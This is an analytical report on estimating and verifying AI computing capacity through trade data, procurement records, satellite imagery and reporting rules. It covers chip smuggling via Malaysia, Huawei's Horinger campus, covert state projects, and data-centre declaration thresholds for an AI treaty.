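China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the Supermicro case's ratio of about 56,000 H100 equivalents per billion dollars, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100 equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's estimate of all smuggling. The direction of the gap is also consistent with smuggling,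 because an importer in China has less reason to disguise the goods than an exporter in Malaysia.

Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they believe the goods are going. China could therefore record a Malaysian server sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that UN trade data treat Hong Kong and China separately, so the same chip can count as an export twice. The trade categories are also broad, and the one for servers includes machines with no AI chips. An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by adding Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong to its exports to China and seeing how much of the gap remains.

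In March 2025 Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was also building many data centres of its own, and buyers were rushing to beat a new American export rule. The surge was a good reason to look at Malaysia, but one-way export figures can't distinguish chips that stayed there from chips that were shipped elsewhere.

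Customs data are also wrong when an exporter misdeclares goods and nobody inspects the shipment. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 officials at Malaysia's main airport seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, that the paperwork described as electric components. The same authorities had seized 72 servers in June. At October's price per server, the two seizures total about $41 million, just over 1% of the two-year gap.

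Epoch AI has used customs records more widely to estimate each country's share of AI chips. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

### Small purchases with names attached

Unlike the records so far, which give totals without end users, tenders and individual shipment records identify end users but don't give totals. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bought as part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

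C4ADS also searched Southeast Asian trade data, which lists each consignment separately. It identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A year earlier, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used the same kind of data and found six shipments worth $642,060.

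The two C4ADS totals add up to about $15 million. At an average of $28,200 each, the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate would be worth about $13 billion, so the documents cover roughly a tenth of 1% of that value. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The documents are strong evidence of who some of the buyers are but nearly useless for estimating how many chips were smuggled.

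Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found the same pattern. It also found that institutions could get access by renting, as Northwestern Polytechnical had done by signing five contracts for computing capacity that included powerful Nvidia chips. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes another institution, a state supercomputing centre under American sanctions.

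A purchase notice doesn't show how a chip entered China. In January 2026 the United States began allowing some H200 exports to China case by case, though not to blacklisted institutions. The H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical could therefore have arrived legally for another customer before a local supplier resold them. The university paid more than $60,000 a chip, over twice Nvidia's average price for that generation, which suggests that such chips were scarce.

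The strongest single case combined serial numbers with financing documents. In late 2026 a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips was found in a Shanghai data centre, and financing documents connected the rack to the site. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which assembled the rack, traced its serial numbers to a sample unit that it had shipped legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte didn't name the customer. Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers to the authorities.

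### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei designs its own chips, so American sales records and foreign customs data don't help much with its data centres. Epoch's researchers studied its Horinger campus mainly through satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, worked as follows:

1. They left out the campus's northern zone, where the buildings have too little cooling equipment for powerful AI chips. Four buildings remained.
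2. They estimated from the cooling equipment that the four could support 286 MW of IT power.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as vapour above the cooling towers and coloured blurs in the images where fans were turning. Three buildings appeared to be running.
4. They worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
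5. They converted the chips at about 0.76 H100e for each 910C, which brought the total to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the three working buildings at 170 MW. Epoch multiplied each building's capacity by the zone's rack occupancy, which an official record gives as about 76%. For the timing of the fourth building, Epoch used a local government's announcement that the building had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

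The Horinger campus gets only about 480 H100e from each megawatt because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. Converting its power at the usual 860 H100e per megawatt would give 146,000 H100e, above the top of Epoch's interval. Estimates of Chinese computing based on power alone, using American ratios, would be too high at every site with Huawei chips.

Epoch's estimate depends on its uncertain figures for Huawei's total sales, but it fits the official total for the zone. The campus would hold a little over half of the nearly 150,000 H100e that the documents imply for all of Horinger, which is plausible for the zone's best-known AI site. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres Epoch has found in China, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times its capacity.

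Financial records contributed almost nothing to this result. Epoch calculated the $6.4 billion cost from its standard price per gigawatt, not from Huawei's accounts. The campus was never secret, since an official ceremony marked the start of work in October 2023. It holds only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so roughly 800,000 are elsewhere.

### Gulf funds and other government buyers

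Gulf states are building AI computing capacity with imported chips, and state-controlled investors are funding much of it. When President Trump visited the region in May 2025, Nvidia made deals to send hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Fudzilla (2025). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns the AI company Humain, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX is one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate.

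The Saudi fund publishes accounts because it borrows from international investors, but the accounts cover its entire, very large portfolio. MGX publishes much less. American records are better because exporters need a government licence to send the chips. Individual licences are confidential, but the US Commerce Department announced in November 2025 that it had authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for Humain and the same number for the Emirati company G42. Together, the approvals cover up to 70,000 chips, or about 175,000 H100e, far less than promised in the May deals. Licences are therefore better evidence than announced deals of how many chips can arrive.

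The Gulf states don't make advanced AI chips, so customs records of imports put a ceiling on how many they can have installed, as long as the shipments are described correctly. Satellite images can show whether the buildings are ready, as they did when Khazna's site in Ajman fell behind its announcements.

The government-backed projects elsewhere that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" leave very different records. European public bodies generally have to advertise large contracts, so outsiders could follow the purchase of JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, from the tender onwards. A private company that builds with a government's encouragement may publish only a press release, and Nvidia doesn't break down its sovereign AI revenue by project.

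### Classified American programmes

The US government also hides some of its own computing. After each financial year, it publishes the total budget of its national intelligence agencies, about $76 billion for 2024, but not how much of that is spent on computers. Manhattan Project spending was similarly hidden within a published total.

Commercial contractors leave more public evidence. The Pentagon announced in December 2022 that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, including classified work, though the individual orders are often secret. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and high-performance computing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 GW across regions that include its secret and top-secret clouds. Those two figures are consistent with Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, at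 which $50 billion would buy about 1.3 GW.

Amazon didn't say how much of this would be for classified use. Local files may list the buildings only as ordinary Amazon data centres, and Amazon will include the servers in its company-wide capex total.

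## Could a state keep a frontier project off the record?

Amazon is known to be building data centres for the US government. A covert project, which its owner deliberately keeps out of public records, would be much harder to arrange. Since 2024, researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty have disagreed about whether a government could hide a project as large as those of the leading AI companies.

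### The case for detection

At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a state building one gigawatt of IT power would spend half of what the United States budgeted for all its national intelligence agencies in 2024. A legislature can approve that much money without knowing its purpose, as Congress did for the Manhattan Project. It's harder to hide the purpose from the builders, utilities and equipment makers who receive the money.

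Estimates of total chip production limit how much anyone could hide, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, that only three firms make the fast memory they need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Of 20.2 million chips (the number matches Epoch's total in H100 equivalents), 15.7 million have a known owner. China holds 1.12 million of the rest, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these too, leaving around a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

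That is a loose limit, since a million H100e would fill the whole Abilene campus. It also depends on complete production figures. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make this kind of accounting misleading. They add that a country that puts more money and skilled staff into its known chip plants has less left for secret ones.

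Large AI projects also involve many people who might reveal them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that developers named in their papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out suppliers' employees and the people who build and maintain the data centres. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group. Baker and colleagues also expect AI developers to need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.

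### The case for secrecy

A secret project could be much smaller than a gigawatt. At the usual rates, 100,000 H100e would need about 116 MW of IT power and cost about $4.4 billion. Spread over two years, the annual cost would be about 3% of the American intelligence budget.

It is also only about a seventeenth of the computing capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so whether it could support a frontier project depends on how quickly developers reduce the computing that training requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes a million H100e today would take 100,000 in about two years. A hidden project using the same methods as everyone else could therefore match the frontier of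 two years earlier with a tenth of the hardware, but it wouldn't catch up with rivals who applied the same improvements to larger clusters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's strong results on limited hardware persuaded some commentators that a small project would be enough.

Scher and Thiergart also think a hidden project would probably be split across several sites. In their example, a state spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and the world already had around 500 data centres above 10 MW. They think a government would accept paying 30% more for the training run to keep it secret. If it put the chips in data centres it already owned, there might be no land purchase, new grid connection or construction loan for analysts to find.

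A state that makes its own chips also avoids the records that foreign sellers and customs offices keep. Unlike companies, governments can classify contracts, take purchase notices offline, exempt sites from public permitting and prosecute employees who leak information.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one extreme way to hide 100,000 H100e. It concludes that a state could do it, but that it would take so much money and time that it would make sense only if concealment was the main aim. The expense isn't much reassurance, because the study also rates less exotic disguises as easier.

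### What the verification papers do with financial evidence

None of the four main papers on verifying compliance with an AI treaty proposes relying on financial records alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives them the most prominence. It lists ten methods and classes financial intelligence and customs analysis among the five that a state could use without the suspected country's consent.

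Wasil and colleagues describe how governments could use financial intelligence and customs data to find hidden AI projects. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, monitor payments to chip makers and compare both with customs data. Customs analysts would look for imports far larger than a country's declared data centres need. The precedent for the financial method is a bank's suspicious-activity report that led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in seized proceeds. The precedent for the customs method is Blue Lantern, a State Department programme that checks sales of American defence equipment before and after shipment. Wasil and colleagues also name weaknesses, such as shell companies, locally made chips and older chips, but give no false-alarm rate for either method.

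Both precedents depend on someone who is bound by the investigating government's rules. The bank had to follow American reporting rules, and Blue Lantern covers exporters who need an American licence. A state that pays its own chip maker through its own bank deals with neither. Without a country's consent, the two methods therefore work only for what it buys abroad.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. More than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would visit many without AI chips, including sensitive government sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 plants make the chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. If they are right, a chip maker's sales records are more useful for monitoring a treaty than building permits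 or construction loans, though Scher and Thiergart would still monitor both chips and buildings.

Baker and colleagues list financial audits, suppliers' records and open sources among 15 supplementary methods. They rely mainly on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and information from people through whistleblowing, interviews and spying. An auditor would check whether an organisation's cash flows add up and whether its spending makes sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would raise questions. A state could forge the documents, but that is riskier when an accountant might report the forgery. Makers of other data-centre equipment could also reveal sites through their public statements or private paperwork.

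On this view, financial records mainly help inspectors decide where to go. Avoiding one check can also expose the project to another. For example, a state that hides a site somewhere unusual may need to hire one of the few companies with experience of such places, and that company's staff could reveal the project.

Harack and colleagues explain that leads matter because a state can hardly prove that it has no secret site, though it can easily prove that it has something by showing it. Treaties therefore start from what states declare, and verifiers look separately for omissions. Harack and colleagues give evidence gathered from outside a supporting role, partly because a government that learns of a violation through spying may keep quiet to protect its source. Public financial records avoid this problem, since anyone can show them to other governments without exposing an agent.

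### Watching chips as banks watch money

A 2026 proposal would monitor AI infrastructure the way banks monitor for money laundering. Banks must know who their customers are, watch their accounts and report suspicious transactions to the government. The proposal would combine company registrations, shipping records, building permits, grid requests, job advertisements, satellite images and water use in one network. The network might then link a new company importing servers to the building it had leased and the power connection it had requested.

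The linking is a good idea, but the 2026 proposal lacks mandatory reporting, the most important part of the banking system. The law requires banks to file reports, and they see transactions that the public can't. The proposal uses only public sources, so nobody would have to file anything. That makes it closer to Epoch's database, or to the data-centre model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An equivalent of the banking system would require chip makers, server assemblers, cloud companies, utilities and banks to report. In a search for a covert state project, the useful reports would come from companies outside that state, because a government can order its own companies to keep quiet.

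Banks in the United States report every cash transaction above $10,000 and, separately, anything that looks suspicious. A fixed threshold for AI could be a number of chips or megawatts, but buyers could stay under it by splitting their orders, as Iraq did with its magnet parts. Scher and Thiergart note that researchers already call the equivalent for AI training "structured training", after a similar practice in finance. Requiring reports of suspicious purchases would catch some of this, but the person filing has to know what a normal purchase looks like. With dozens of new cloud companies buying AI servers in 2026, a large order from an unfamiliar firm is normal.

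Then there are the false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which they consider an undercount. Suppose there are 1,000 and one of them is a covert AI site. Suppose also that the alarm catches a covert site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- False alarms: 999 × 0.05 = about 50
- Chance that a given alarm is real: 0.9 ÷ 50.9 = 1.8%

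Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100e, would cover 10,000 to 30,000 data centres. If there were 20,000, the same alarm would produce about 1,000 false reports for one hidden site.

Linking records could help. A second check that was equally accurate and independent of the first would cut the 50 false alarms to two or three, while still catching the hidden site 81% of the time. In practice, both checks would often be wrong about the same sites. A cryptocurrency mine run by an obscure company, for example, can have a large, steady power load, imported hardware and an unclear owner, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites.

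An investigator who gets a report from a bank can ask a court for the account records. A treaty body would need an agreed right to inspect, and it would lose a lot of goodwill if it used that right 50 times for every real case. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a related problem with faults in the systems that monitor what chips do. If inspectors treat every fault as cheating, the agreement collapses, but if everyone ignores faults, a cheat can disguise a real violation as a fault. Strange payments and gaps in inventories raise the same difficulty.

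### What finding nothing proves

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden site, then searches the records and finds nothing. How far the analyst should lower that estimate depends on the detection rate, meaning the chance that the search would have found a site if one existed.

Imagine 1,000 such countries, 100 of which have a hidden site. If the detection rate is 90%, the search finds 90 of the sites and misses 10. It also finds nothing in the 900 countries without one. Of the 910 countries where it finds nothing, 10 have a site, or 1.1%. If the detection rate is 25%, the search misses 75 sites, and 75 of 975 is 7.7%. In symbols, with p for the starting probability and d for the detection rate:

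remaining probability = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A search that would probably have missed the site therefore says little when it finds nothing.

How often satellites detect a data centre depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect those above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e. In the test they rely on, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. They warn that this is a single study of sites nobody was trying to hide. They say nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

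The chance of detection also depends on where the chips come from. The next table uses made-up detection rates, because nobody has measured the real ones. The chip trail covers sales, payments and customs records, and the site trail covers permits, power, construction and images. The combined rate assumes the two trails are independent, and the last column again starts from 10%.

| Hidden site | Chips | Chip trail | Site trail | Either trail | Probability left after finding nothing |
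|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | Imported | 60% | 75% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1 GW | Home-made | 10% | 75% | 78% | 2.4% |
| 100 MW | Imported | 40% | 40% | 64% | 3.8% |
| 100 MW | Home-made | 10% | 40% | 46% | 5.7% |
| 10 MW | Imported | 20% | 10% | 28% | 7.4% |
| 10 MW | Home-made | 10% | 10% | 19% | 8.3% |

Using domestically made chips removes most of the evidence from chip purchases, but it can make the site easier to find because it needs more power. At the 480 H100e per megawatt that Huawei gets at Horinger, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 208 MW instead of 116 MW.

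The independence assumption is generous, because a government that is good at hiding purchases is probably good at hiding buildings too. If the two trails always failed together, the combined rate in the first row would be 75%, leaving 2.7%. Repeating the search every year has the same limit. Five independent searches, each with a 25% chance of finding a site, would together find it 76% of the time, but five searches of the same incomplete records are hardly better than one.

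Splitting the project among small sites can make discovery more likely. If each of 20 small sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, somebody would find at least one of them 88% of the time, compared with 40% for a single 100 MW site under the table's site trail. Splitting lowers the chance of any discovery only if each site's chance is below about 2.5%, which is plausible when the chips go into data centres the government already runs. Discovering one small site also wouldn't reveal the other 19, or even show that it was part of something larger.

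Analysts who start with different estimates of the probability that a hidden site exists can still disagree after the same search finds nothing. An estimate of 50% would fall to 9% if the search had a 90% chance of detecting a hidden site, but only to 43% if it had a 25% chance. A site's absence from a public database should change these estimates little, because Epoch's database covers less than half of the capacity that suppliers have delivered.

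Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each side's number was a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty rather than an expert calculation from seismograph readings. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

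### Which projects would leave a trail

The financial trail should expose a new gigawatt campus in a country that imports its chips. Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, for instance, would need American export licences, foreign suppliers and a very large construction site. A private company building at this scale without its government's help would also struggle to hide the project, because its lenders and landlords keep their own records.

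A country that has to smuggle its chips is an intermediate case. Foreign sellers, prosecutors and customs data can show roughly how many chips are arriving, as they have for China, but rarely where the chips end up. If the state installs them in small groups at existing sites, the financial evidence may suggest that a project exists but not where it is.

The hardest states to check are those with their own chip industry, today mainly China and the United States. The Chinese government could use chips from Huawei, which does not publish its output. The US government could secretly order chips from Nvidia, whose reported revenue would include the sale without identifying the buyer. A quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity already has no clear owner. A purchase of 100,000 H100e would be about 0.5% of the estimated 20 million that suppliers had sold by the end of 2025, far smaller than the errors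 in those estimates.

If a state used a declared data centre for a forbidden training run, no purchase record would reveal it. The chips, the building and the electricity bill could all be as declared, and Harack and colleagues stress that a site's size and hardware don't show what it is computing.

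## 2023 to 2026: reporting duties in law and in treaty proposals

An AI treaty could require each member to make a *declaration* of its facilities, purchases or spending. Inspectors looking for hidden data centres would start from the declared ones. Governments can only declare what they know, and they know little about private data centres unless they make companies report. Since 2023, American and European officials have written several rules that require more disclosure than company accounts do, most of them about electricity.

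### The American proposal on large clusters

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports. Companies training the most powerful models had to describe their training plans, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Outside analysts were trying to work out the same facts from permits and satellite images.

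In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed regular reporting in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau, which also enforces export controls, wanted quarterly reports from American companies and other "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company would report any activity above the thresholds, including activity planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions.

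Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second over links of 300 gigabits a second or faster. In the units analysts use, the cluster threshold comes to:

- 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100 = about 50,500 H100e
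- 50,500 ÷ 860 H100e per MW = about 59 MW of IT power
- 59 MW at $38 billion per GW = about $2.2 billion

The finished Abilene campus would have twenty times the threshold computing power. A cluster at the threshold could complete a 10²⁶ training run in 12 days at its theoretical peak, or in five weeks at a third of it. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical hidden project has 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each with a tenth of the threshold computing power, so none of them would have to be reported as a cluster.

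Oracle, as the owner of the chips at Abilene, would probably have filed a report, and so would OpenAI for any large training run there. The government could then have connected the two companies without waiting for an announcement, but the public could not have used the reports this way because the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the proposal, generally bars publication of companies' answers.

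In January 2024, the Commerce Department separately proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. The rule would have covered some of the information about Chinese customers that the four big cloud companies later would not give ChinaTalk.

In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, when both rules were still proposals. The Defense Production Act doesn't depend on that order, so a later president could probably revive the cluster reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

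### What European operators report

A European Union reporting scheme has been in force since 6 June 2024. It applies to data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, according to DLA Piper (2024). Five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would reach that threshold.

The operator sends a yearly report to a European database. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024), the report names the site, its owner and its operator, and otherwise mostly covers energy, water and heat. The operator also reports the capacity of its computing equipment, but only for equipment installed after the scheme began, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive* by the industry association EUDCA. The report doesn't include the number or models of AI chips.

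The European Commission publishes the database only in aggregated form. National governments must also make each operator publish a shorter set of facts about its own site, including the owner, the municipality and the installed power, as the European Commission (2026) restates in a draft on labelling data centres. An American analyst would have to find these facts in a county's permit files. The underlying directive lets operators withhold trade secrets and exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

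European law directly requires companies to disclose computing power only when they train a model. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power they used and to notify the Commission if the total passes 10²⁵ operations. The duty applies to the chip user, who doesn't have to disclose in the notice who owned the chips or where they were. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also defines its largest models by training operations, with a threshold of 10²⁶, but doesn't require anyone to report a computing cluster.

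### Counting American electricity

The US government doesn't have a full list of the country's data centres. In 2018 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, piloted a survey of 50 data-centre buildings. It concluded in *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) that it needed a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation.

In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but had to stop after two of them sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each about at least one site. EIA told Senator Elizabeth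 Warren that the pilots were the cheapest way to learn which questions would work in a mandatory survey.

On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual national survey, starting in 2027, of every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. It expects about 1,400 filers and would publish only aggregate results, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice leaves open whether companies must respond. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a data centre, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

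A few days later, on 3 December, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*. One provision requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly survey of utilities, 商傳媒 reports. EIA already publishes the form's data for each utility, so if a small utility has a single large data centre, the new figures could come close to revealing that site's consumption. FERC has also approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

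A bill from two House Democrats would go furthest in making reports public. It would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental impact to the EPA every year, and the EPA would post the reports without confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Reporting was voluntary in the 2024 version of the bill.

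| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster rule, proposed 2024 | Chip owners and model developers | Large clusters and training runs, six-month plans | Commerce Department | No |
| EU scheme, since 2024 | Operators from 500 kW | Energy, water, newer equipment | EU database | Totals, plus a short list for each site |
| EIA survey, proposed for 2027 | Data centres from 1 MW | Energy use and site characteristics | EIA | Totals only |
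| Form 861, under the 2026 act | Utilities | Electricity for computing sites | EIA | Probably, by utility |
| House bill, 2026 | AI data centres above 50 MW | Environmental impact | EPA | Yes, except commercial secrets |

None of these electricity reports would give a chip count, so analysts would still have to work out which chips each site holds.

Two outside estimates could expose a badly wrong answer to the EIA survey. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers used satellite images and industry research to list 403 hyperscale data centres, 142 of them in Virginia. Any of the 403 that doesn't file would be easy to notice. The energy figures are a looser check, because the Harvard team left out smaller sites and any it couldn't verify, and it worked from each site's power capacity, not from meter readings. Aldern's *Data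 centers’ electricity use is soaring* puts the Virginia sites at about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while the utility Dominion put data centres at 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold.

The other estimate, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), is based on shipments of computing equipment and a model of how much electricity each device uses, so it doesn't depend on finding buildings. If operators reported far less electricity use in total than this estimate, either the model would be wrong or some operators would have left something out.

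### What states already declare to one another

Since the early 1980s, the UN has collected and published governments' figures on their military spending. Each government may report its latest year's spending in detail or as a single number. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies the figures. About 80 states reported in the best year, 2002, and by the late 2010s the number had roughly halved. Definitions also vary, much as they do for capex. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has long put China's spending well above the official budget, partly because it counts paramilitary police and some research that the budget leaves out. Since both figures can be given in good faith, a declared total is very hard to contradict.

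The UN's arms register, set up in 1991, is easier to check because it covers things that change hands. Governments report how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons they exported and imported, and name the other country. Every sale should therefore appear twice, and an exporter's report can reveal a purchase that the buyer did not report. In practice the two reports often disagree, sometimes because governments use different delivery dates or define armoured vehicles differently. Reporting is voluntary here too, and participation has roughly halved from a peak of more than 120 states a year. States may also report weapons they buy from their own factories, but the register's main purpose is to record transfers between countries. A similar register for AI chips would therefore show Saudi Arabia's imports but not Huawei's sales within China.

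Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declarations are compulsory and inspectors check them. Each member must pass laws requiring its chemical companies to report, and it forwards their reports to the treaty's organisation in The Hague. The thresholds depend on how dangerous the chemical is. For widely used chemicals such as phosgene, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must be declared, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to routine inspection. In a normal year inspectors visit a couple of hundred of the several thousand declared plants.

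Inspectors don't find undeclared stocks by visiting declared plants. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, and inspectors verified the mustard gas it showed them. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported hundreds of filled shells that his officials had concealed. Any member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

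The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors visited declared nuclear sites while enrichment programmes continued elsewhere. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states now apply. Every quarter, an exporting state must report its sales of specially designed nuclear equipment, such as centrifuge rotors, including the quantity, date and intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. These reports would have covered some of Iraq's centrifuge orders, but probably not the unfinished iron for the magnets at its Tarmiya enrichment plant. They also depend on each state's consent. When Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, the IAEA lost its right to the reports and to the extra visits the protocol allows.

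In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors could contradict the declaration because it was specific and the plutonium carried physical evidence of its age. They could not have checked a declared spending total by sampling.

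### Thresholds in the AI proposals

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a registry that would track the owners of advanced chips from the factory onward, with inspectors checking a sample of the chips. The reports by Wasil, Harack and Baker and their colleagues also rely on declared sites or chips, but leave negotiators to set most of the numbers.

The most specific text is the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. MIRI wants to stop the development of superhuman AI until researchers know how to control it. Its draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Commerce's threshold, and monitor runs of 10²² or more. States would also have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents on their territory and move it into a declared facility under international monitoring.

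| Threshold | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 0.02 MW | 16 |
| EU reporting scheme | 0.5 MW | 430 |
| EIA's proposed survey | 1 MW | 860 |
| Satellites find sites reliably | 10 MW | 8,600 |
| FERC's register and the House bill | About 36 MW | 31,000 |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | 59 MW | 50,500 |

The table uses 860 H100e per megawatt throughout and assumes that a 50 MW site has about 36 MW of computers. A low threshold makes it harder to cheat by splitting a project, but it also makes outside records less likely to contradict a false report. Sixteen H100e draw about as much power as a few busy restaurants, so neither a utility nor a satellite would notice them. MIRI's draft therefore depends on chip makers' records and would also put chip production under monitoring. That would work for new chips, but inspectors would have to start from incomplete sales records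 for the millions sold before the treaty.

### A sample declaration

A declaration that outsiders could test with existing records might contain the items below. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Item | Threshold | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites: location, owner, IT power, opening date | 10 MW of IT power, at one site or across one owner's smaller sites | Satellite images of cooling equipment |
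| Chips bought, sold or made: model, number, other party | 1,000 H100e per owner per quarter | The supplier's sales records |
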